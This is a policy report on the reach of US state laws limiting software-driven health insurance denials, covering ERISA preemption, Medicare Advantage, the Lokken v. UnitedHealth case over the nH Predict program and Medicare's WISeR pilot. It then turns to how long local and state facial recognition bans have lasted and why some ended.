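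Cigna, another large insurer, faces a suit over its PxDx program. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that the program let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. KFF Health News quoted Cigna's chief executive telling lawmakers that AI is "never used for a denial", and a spokesperson said that AI does not power the company's claims process. Both accounts could be true if PxDx is a simple program that matches billing codes, in which case a law that covers only "AI" may not apply to it.

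### What the state laws require

California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, binds health plans, insurers and their contractors, and covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". According to DLA Piper (2024), the law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may make that decision, based on the patient's records. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) groups all such programs as "decision support tools", so it matters little in California whether a program counts as AI.

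*Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026) lists four states that passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2025: Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas. *AI health insurance laws* (RISE, 2026) adds Connecticut to the earlier states and lists seven new laws from 2026, bringing the total to 13 states. Washington's law took effect on June 11, Iowa's on July 1 and Alabama's on October 1. Laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's on January 1, 2028.

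Many of these laws are weaker than California's because they bar only denials based *solely* on AI. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes Washington's as perhaps the most comprehensive of the new laws. Washington's law also bars AI only from being the sole basis for a denial, but it requires a human reviewer to evaluate the patient's history. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each file might satisfy the wording of a weaker law. Mondaq reports that Nebraska's law applies to an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm". This wording leaves more room to argue that the law doesn't cover a program like PxDx.

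The laws also differ on disclosure. Utah will require insurers to tell its insurance department and the public when they use AI to review requests. Iowa's law has no AI reporting requirement, according to the National Law Review. Without such reports, regulators may learn that software made a decision only if a patient complains, and few patients know what software their insurer uses.

The Trump administration has not challenged these laws. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had still not published the list of burdensome state AI laws that was due in March.

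### Why employer plans escape

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) sets federal rules for the benefits that private employers provide. Three of its clauses determine whether a state's limits on AI apply to an employer's health plan.

The preemption clause overrides state laws that "relate to" employer benefit plans. A law on how health plans decide claims clearly relates to them, so if this were the only clause, SB 1120 could not apply to any private employer's plan.

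ERISA's savings clause exempts state laws that regulate insurance from preemption. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an Illinois law that gave patients an independent medical review of an insurer's denial. A state limit on how insurers use software would probably survive for the same reason, so it would apply when an employer buys coverage from an insurer.

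The "deemer" clause limits the savings clause by barring states from deeming an employer's own plan to be an insurance company in order to regulate it. This protects self-funded plans, which large employers often use. In these plans, the employer pays workers' medical bills from its own funds and hires an insurer only to handle the paperwork.

In *FMC v. Holliday* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the deemer clause exempts self-funded employer plans from state insurance laws. FMC's self-funded plan had paid medical bills for Cynthia Holliday, an employee's daughter who was hurt in a car accident. When she later recovered money from the driver, FMC asked her to repay the plan. Pennsylvania law barred such demands. The Court found that the law regulated insurance but could not be applied to FMC's plan. States could still regulate the insurers that sell policies to other employers.

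Suppose a restaurant chain in Sacramento buys a Cigna policy for its staff, while a factory next door funds its own plan and pays Cigna to review the claims. Cigna could run both sets of claims through the same program, but SB 1120 would protect only the restaurant's workers. Workers at either business probably wouldn't know which kind of plan they had.

A state might try to regulate the administrator instead of the plan. Colorado's law names pharmacy benefit managers and private review companies, according to *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's, 2026). In 2020 the Supreme Court let Arkansas regulate what benefit managers pay pharmacies, because that law affected only costs. But a rule on who may deny a claim controls how a plan makes its central decisions, so courts would probably not let a state apply it to a self-funded plan.

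Federal Labor Department rules require self-funded plans to explain a denial and let workers appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. If the appeal depends on medical judgment, that person must consult a health professional. The rules do not require a health professional to make the initial decision, so software could legally issue the first denial.

### Medicare Advantage and the Lokken case

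Medicare Advantage lets people receive Medicare benefits through a private insurer that the government pays. Congress has expressly preempted state law here too. Federal standards "supersede any State law or regulation" on these plans, except for licensing laws and laws on insurers' solvency. Until Congress changed the clause in 2003, it overrode only state laws inconsistent with the federal standards, so a state could add to them.

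*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* tests how much remains. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to Potter, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and other patients or their families sued in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict program in place of doctors, regardless of what the treating physician recommended, and required employees to follow it or risk dismissal. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides coverage.

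The plaintiffs say that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. Potter notes that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials is probably lower than the 90% that news reports have cited. Nobody has reviewed a random sample of the denials that patients did not contest.

Medicare patients must normally finish a four-stage appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement. They had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that neared the last stage, so that no case ever reached a court.

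In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims. These included insurance bad faith, unjust enrichment, and other claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California law. They would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's coverage decisions were reasonable, which federal rules already govern. The plaintiffs argued that the state laws only supplemented the federal standards, but Tunheim found the standards too specific to leave room for that.

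Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without applying any state insurance rule. Tunheim later limited the claims to breaches of those documents, so an insurer could weaken future claims by rewriting its statement about who makes the decisions.

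Courts have read the clause broadly elsewhere. In July 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the clause also preempts state-law claims over how UnitedHealth markets these plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). In a suit against Humana, which also used nH Predict, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed some claims and kept others (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*).

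The Lokken plaintiffs have since won access to internal documents on the program's goals and on whether it was meant to replace physicians' judgment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce them but lets it withhold the source code, data and rules. In the order, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth adopted the program and a new claims manager together, so the rise cannot be attributed to the software alone.

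In the latest ruling, on September 1, 2026, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a "filed-rate" defense, which bars damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) had objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), which records the ruling, Elkins also asked both sides to propose new deadlines. These may push back the dates in the court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), which had the plaintiffs asking by December 31 to represent a class and the case ready for trial in December 2027.

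### The federal rules for Medicare Advantage

The state claims in *Lokken* failed because federal rules already cover the subject, and those rules resemble SB 1120. A Medicare Advantage insurer must judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Other rules set deadlines and let patients appeal to reviewers outside the company.

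In 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance applying these rules to AI. An insurer may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but may not end coverage based on a predicted length of stay alone. Holland & Knight (2026) describes federal guidance on insurers' AI as relatively sparse, though CMS has set safeguards for prior authorization in these plans.

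On paper, then, a Californian in Medicare Advantage has much the same right to a human decision as a neighbor with an insured plan. The larger difference is enforcement. California's regulators can act against an insurer that breaks SB 1120, but only CMS can enforce the Medicare rules, and patients must mostly rely on appeals. In 2023, according to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests, or about 6%. Patients won more than 80% of their appeals, but they appealed only about 12% of the denials, leaving about 2.8 million unchallenged.

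### How many Californians SB 1120 reaches

About 37 million Californians have health insurance, and the state regulates coverage for about 22 million of them, or 60%. These include about 14 million people with insured employer, public-employee or individual coverage and about 8 million in Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid program for people with low incomes. SB 1120 applies to Medi-Cal plans only if the state has any necessary federal approval. If Medi-Cal plans are excluded, the law covers about 38% of insured Californians.

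Most of the rest have Medicare, which covers about 7 million Californians, or belong to self-funded employer plans.

California is a favorable case for state limits because many of its employers buy coverage from health maintenance organizations such as Kaiser, which state law can reach. Nationally, about two-thirds of workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, which state limits cannot reach. Employer plans cover roughly half of all insured Americans, so the plans that employers buy from insurers cover about 17 in every 100. People who buy their own policies add about 7 more. A typical state's law therefore reaches about a quarter of insured residents, plus any Medicaid patients it covers.

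### WISeR, a federal pilot in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a pilot program called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington must get approval for certain services, including steroid injections, nerve stimulators and some back surgery, or Medicare may not pay them. CMS hired six technology companies to review the requests and invited them to use AI.

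Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes how the companies are paid. The Government Accountability Office found that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The second safeguard works only if patients appeal, and few did so in Medicare Advantage.

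The launch went badly, and between January and March CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or questionable patterns of denials. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the EFF obtained by suing, including reports of patient harm. In June, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quoted critics who called the trial "horrendous". Those complaints show that the program caused delays, but not how many denials were wrong.

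The best evidence of the program's effect comes from a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Levin-Scherz (2026) summarizes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15% in the six states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services outside the program did not change significantly, so doctors do not seem to have switched patients to other procedures. The data include patients without Medicare, so these figures may understate the effect on Medicare patients.

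A decline does not show whether the care was unnecessary. The program targets services that often do little good, but Levin-Scherz notes that some patients might still benefit from them. Yaver argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026) that the paperwork delays critical care for the people who need it most. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to follow the patients whose treatment did not go ahead.

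WISeR is still running and is due to last until the end of 2031. Senate Democrats tried to end it in July 2026 but lost a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Arizona, Texas and Washington all have laws against denials by AI alone, but they cannot apply them to a federal program. CMS chose states with persistently high use of the targeted services, so these laws do not explain why AI review arrived there.

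### Whether exempt plans use more AI

No published data compare the use of AI in state-regulated and exempt plans. Denial rates are also hard to compare. Since March 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers and those selling on the federal insurance marketplace have had to publish the share of prior authorization requests they deny, but not whether software had a role. Self-funded plans do not have to publish these figures.

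The known dates are evidence against the idea that state laws pushed AI into exempt plans. NaviHealth began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, more than five years before SB 1120 took effect. Most covered workers were already in self-funded plans by then, and employers had older reasons to choose them, such as avoiding state premium taxes and state rules on which treatments to cover. The state laws therefore left these uses in place. Insurers could still shift automated denials toward exempt plans, but some may find it cheaper to apply the strictest state's rule to everyone than to run two review systems.

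Maryland requires some of the disclosure needed to answer the question. Its 2025 law makes insurers report every quarter whether they used AI or other software in decisions to refuse care, according to the American Medical Association. A state cannot extend that duty to self-funded plans, because in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016) the Supreme Court held that ERISA stopped Vermont from demanding such a plan's claims data. The Labor Department could require the reports from self-funded plans, and CMS could add the same question to the reports it already collects from Medicare Advantage insurers.

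The most useful report would come from an insurer that handles both insured and self-funded employer plans in one state. For each kind of plan, it would list the number of requests, the denials, the denials recommended by software and the appeals that patients won. If software-recommended denials fell in the insured plans after the state's law took effect and rose in the self-funded ones, that would be evidence of displacement. If they fell in both, the law would have affected plans it doesn't legally cover.

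## How long city and state restrictions have lasted

Federal law can stop a state limit from applying to a health plan, and a state can overrule its cities. But restrictions on facial recognition have usually ended because the council or legislature that passed them had set an expiry date or later changed its mind.

### Counting the restrictions

No government agency keeps a register of state and local limits on facial recognition, so any count depends on lists kept by campaigners and researchers. The EFF's undated list has 17 cities and counties that ban government use. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) lists 16. Thirteen places appear on both lists, so together they cover 20. Tracol mistakenly leaves out Boston and puts Berkeley in Massachusetts, while the EFF still includes New Orleans, which gave up its ban in 2022.

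Seven more places bring the count to 27. Alameda, Anchorage, Austin and Bellingham, Washington, limited their own governments' use of facial recognition. Baltimore restricted mostly private use, and New York City and Erie County regulate only private businesses. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with police bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, and the combined list gives the same figures. The list may still be missing small towns and police departments that gave up the technology without a law.

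| Fate by late 2026 | Cities and counties |
|---|---|
| No sign of repeal or expiry (23) | California: Alameda, Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco, Santa Cruz. Massachusetts: Boston, Brookline, Cambridge, Northampton, Somerville, Worcester. Elsewhere: Anchorage, Bellingham, Erie County, Jackson (Mississippi), King County (Washington), Madison, Minneapolis, New York City, Pittsburgh, Portland (Maine), Portland (Oregon), Teaneck (New Jersey) |
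| Replaced with looser rules (1) | New Orleans |
| Expired (1) | Baltimore |
| Probably expired (1) | Springfield, Massachusetts |
| Probably overridden by the state (1) | Austin |

The top row is less certain than the others because trackers can miss a quiet repeal. Tracol wrote in 2025 that all 16 bans he listed were in force, but one was Springfield's moratorium, which by his own account lasted only until 2025.

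Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted 15 states that limited police use of facial recognition at the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. California, which let its limit lapse, and New York bring the total to 17. Oregon's limit dates from 2017, and New Jersey's comes from a 2023 court ruling that prosecutors must tell defendants when police used the technology. Virginia has changed its law twice, and Vermont amended its 2020 ban to let police search lawfully seized devices in child exploitation cases. In December 2020, New York halted the technology in schools until at least July 2022 (Lieberman, 2020, *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?*). The state's education commissioner made the ban permanent in 2023.

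These figures cover only proposals that became law. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell facial recognition technology, found that bans and severe limits on it had failed in at least 17 states in 2020 and 2021, according to SDM's *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021).

### Virginia's near-ban, its replacement and its return

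In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from buying or deploying facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorized it. No statute did, so the law worked as a ban from that July. It did not cover the State Police.

Virginia's legislature replaced its facial recognition ban within a year. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) reports that the new law won 54 votes in the House and 27 in the Senate, with support from both parties and from every senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. The association argued that legislators had passed the ban quickly and with little review during the pandemic.

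Virginia's 2022 law allowed campus police to use facial recognition for 14 purposes, including identifying someone they reasonably suspected of a crime (Code of Virginia, *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*). The software had to find the right person at least 98% of the time in federal tests. Police could not cite a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, and an operator who ran a search for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanor.

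The association called this the most stringent law in the country, while Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* described it as mainly "subjective guidelines that allow for broad police use". Both descriptions are partly right. Few states required any accuracy testing, but reasonable suspicion is easier to meet than the probable cause Maine requires.

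The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a police training guide from the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council, lists the whole 2022 law as expiring on July 1, 2026, and lists no new facial recognition law to replace it. In mid-July, the state's code showed the 2021 wording back in effect for campus police. The same should be true for local police, so Virginia's near-ban has returned unless the legislature has acted since.

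The State Police's only rules on facial recognition were in the 2022 act, so its expiry removed those rules without reviving a ban. The 2021 wording forbids local departments to "purchase or deploy" the technology but does not mention asking another agency for a search. A local detective could therefore argue that the law allows a request to the State Police, who are no longer bound by the 2022 act's limits on what they search for. A rise in such requests after July 2026 would be good evidence of displacement, because Virginia's local departments could lawfully run their own searches for the previous four years.

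### Expired limits in California and Baltimore

California's 2019 law barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras and other cameras that officers carry. It took effect in January 2020 and expired three years later. An attempt in the state Senate to make it permanent failed, according to CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US*.

The law's supporters disagreed about what should follow it. Assemblyman Phil Ting, who had backed the moratorium, proposed a bill that would allow police to use the technology under certain rules. The ACLU, his former ally, preferred a rival bill that would have banned the technology on body cameras through 2034, according to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. By January 2025 California had neither renewed nor replaced the law. The expiry may have changed little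 at first, because Axon, the largest maker of body cameras, had decided in 2019 not to add face matching to its cameras.

Baltimore's 2021 ordinance mostly restricted private use of facial recognition. With few exceptions, it made it a crime for businesses and residents to use the technology, and it barred the city from buying it. It exempted the city's police department, which the state controlled at the time. The council could have extended the ordinance but let it expire at the end of 2022. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) still listed Baltimore's ban among local restrictions almost four years later.

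Baltimore's shops no longer face a local ban on facial recognition, but the city's police, whom that ban did not cover, now face state limits. A 2024 Maryland law lets police use the technology only to investigate certain serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about its use.

### Rules that have held

San Francisco's facial recognition ban is more than seven years old, but the law around it has become weaker. Supervisors made violations harder to challenge in court in 2019 and voted for less frequent audits in July 2026. Proposition E, a 2024 ballot measure, lets police try new surveillance technology such as drones and cameras without the board's approval, but it left the ban in place, so police may not try face searches this way.

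Boston's ban has lasted since June 2020 and Maine's law since October 2021, with no sign that either has been loosened. Portland, Maine, strengthened its ban within three months by letting people whom police scanned unlawfully collect at least $1,000 per violation. The newest rule, Erie County's ban on business use, has been in force since June 2026.

### Why restrictions end

Five restrictions have definitely ended.

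| Restriction | In force | Cause of its end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's near-ban | July 2021 to June 2022 | Legislature changed its mind | Rules allowing 14 uses |
| New Orleans's ban | December 2020 to mid-2022 | Council changed its mind | Searches through the State Police in violent crime cases |
| Baltimore's moratorium | September 2021 to December 2022 | Expiry | Nothing |
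| California's body-camera limit | January 2020 to December 2022 | Expiry | Nothing by January 2025 |
| Virginia's 2022 rules | July 2022 to June 2026 | Expiry | The 2021 near-ban |

Expiry is the most common reason these restrictions have ended. Three have expired, or four if Springfield's moratorium has lapsed. Two others ended because legislators changed their minds. The Texas AI act, a state law, may have ended Austin's restriction. No court has struck down any of the restrictions on the combined lists.

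Expiry is hard to separate from a change of mind, since California legislators had a chance to keep the limit and did not take it. But an expiry date means that supporters must find a majority to keep a ban, rather than opponents having to find one to repeal it. A divided legislature will therefore usually let a temporary ban expire, even if it would not have repealed a permanent one.

State AI laws that don't concern policing have faced more outside pressure. BIPA has been in force since 2008 and has no expiry date, but federal labor law bars many union members from suing under it, and the Illinois legislature reduced its damages in 2024. Colorado's legislature rewrote the state's AI act before it took effect, while the Justice Department and xAI were challenging it in court. Both laws threatened companies with significant costs, whereas a ban on police use only means losing a customer.

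### What the lasting rules have in common

Of the 27 local restrictions, 25 have no known expiry date, and a council has repealed only one of those. The other two had expiry dates, and both seem to have lapsed. Vermont's ban lasts "until otherwise approved" by the legislature, so it stays in force if nobody acts. This suggests that having an expiry date matters more than whether legislators call a measure temporary. New York's school moratorium is the exception, because a state agency had to study the subject and could impose a permanent ban itself. With so few temporary rules, one or two different votes would change the pattern.

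Bans that remain in force often include a private right to sue, as in San Francisco, Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a study by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, also found three localities whose surveillance ordinances let courts suppress evidence. These provisions encourage police to obey a ban but do little to stop a council from repealing it. BIPA's history suggests they may even make a law less likely to last, by giving the people it restricts a reason to lobby against it.

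Rules that allow searches with a warrant or court order have also lasted. Massachusetts has required a court order for most police searches since its 2020 reform. Montana adopted a warrant requirement in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Laperruque argues that warrants should cause police little trouble, because a picture of someone committing a crime is usually probable cause. If so, police have less reason to seek repeal of a warrant rule than of a ban. But Montana's and Utah's rules are too new to support this argument, and Virginia's 2022 rules, which also let police search, did not last.

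Politics and police habits may matter more than any of these features. Eleven of the 23 surviving local rules are in California or Massachusetts, and police in San Francisco and Boston were not using the technology when their cities banned it. In New Orleans, state and federal agencies had been running searches for the police, who wanted them back after the ban. That is a plausible reason for the repeal, but the evidence comes mainly from one city.

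### Crime and the case for repeal

Both legislative reversals came in 2022, after a national rise in homicides. The Reuters report *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) cites a 67% increase in New Orleans homicides over two years, as well as increased lobbying by developers. Supporters of repeal argued that when police have a picture of a murderer, they should be able to use a tool that might identify the person.

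Rising violent crime, and the hope that facial recognition would help with it, helped lead cities and states to reconsider their bans. Lobbying also played a part, and California's and Baltimore's limits had expiry dates from the start, so Tracol goes too far in calling crime and that hope the "single reason". Bans have not returned as crime has fallen. Homicides have dropped sharply nationwide since 2022, but Anchorage's 2023 ordinance is the only local government ban on the combined lists since 2021.

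The results of repeal are less impressive than the argument for it. New Orleans city records show one arrest from the State Police searches that the council authorized in 2022. The comparison of 268 cities linked facial recognition to lower homicide rates, but that evidence is only suggestive. The crime argument for repeal is strongest for a single serious case with a clear photo, and a warrant rule would also let police search that photo.

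### Wrongful arrests and the case against repeal

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a shop's video. It was the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a false match. By April 2026, the ACLU had counted more than a dozen such arrests, according to the campaign Ban the Scan. Mills reports that the ACLU filed suits over two of them in 2026, in Maryland and Florida.

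The dozen known wrongful arrests are a minimum, because police often don't disclose that they used the software, and people who were wrongly arrested may never find out why. The number is small compared with the two million searches that police had run on Clearview alone by June 2024, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

Supporters of bans also cite a 2019 federal study, which found that some algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Those figures come from one-to-one matching, the kind that unlocks a phone. Police searches compare one face with many, and for that task the study found higher error rates for Black women in particular. Software has since improved, but a search of millions of photos can still return a stranger who looks like the suspect.

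Many wrongful arrests begin with an officer who trusts a match too much. Seven states forbid police to arrest someone based solely on a match, but Laperruque points out that weak additional evidence can satisfy such a rule. In one New York case, an officer showed a witness only the matched photo and asked for confirmation. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams goes further, requiring police to find independent evidence before putting a matched person in a photo lineup, use a different picture in the lineup, and not tell the witness about the match.

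The wrongful arrests support strict rules on evidence at least as well as they support a ban. The argument for a ban is that police will not reliably follow such rules. San Francisco's officers asked outside agencies for searches after a bulletin told them not to, which gives that argument some support. But those officers also broke a ban, so police may not reliably follow a ban either.

### The federal moratorium bill

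Representatives Pramila Jayapal, Rashida Tlaib and Ayanna Pressley and Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley, all Democrats, reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on September 25, 2026. The bill would bar federal agencies from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Agencies could use such systems if Congress explicitly authorized them, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026). Virginia's 2021 law works the same way.

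The bill would also withhold federal grants from states and local governments that do not pass matching bans, according to Mills. Congress has to offer money because the anticommandeering rule bars it from ordering states to restrict their own police. The 2020 version relied on Byrne grants, a federal program for state and local policing, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). Those grants are worth a few hundred million dollars a year, while states and localities spend more than $100 billion on police, so a state that valued the technology could afford to lose them.

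Trump's 2025 executive order used the same method for the opposite purpose, but a condition written by Congress would be on firmer legal ground.

If the bill passed, it would close the carve-out for federal agents and stop city police from getting searches from the FBI. Shops and private camera networks could still scan faces. The 2020 version had no time limit, so it would not have lapsed as California's law did.

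The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Versions introduced in 2020, 2021 and 2023 all failed. *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2023) named eight sponsors, while the 2026 bill has five, none of them Republican. Like the other pending bills, it expires in early January 2027. Even if Democrats controlled the House, the bill would still have to pass the Senate and get either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
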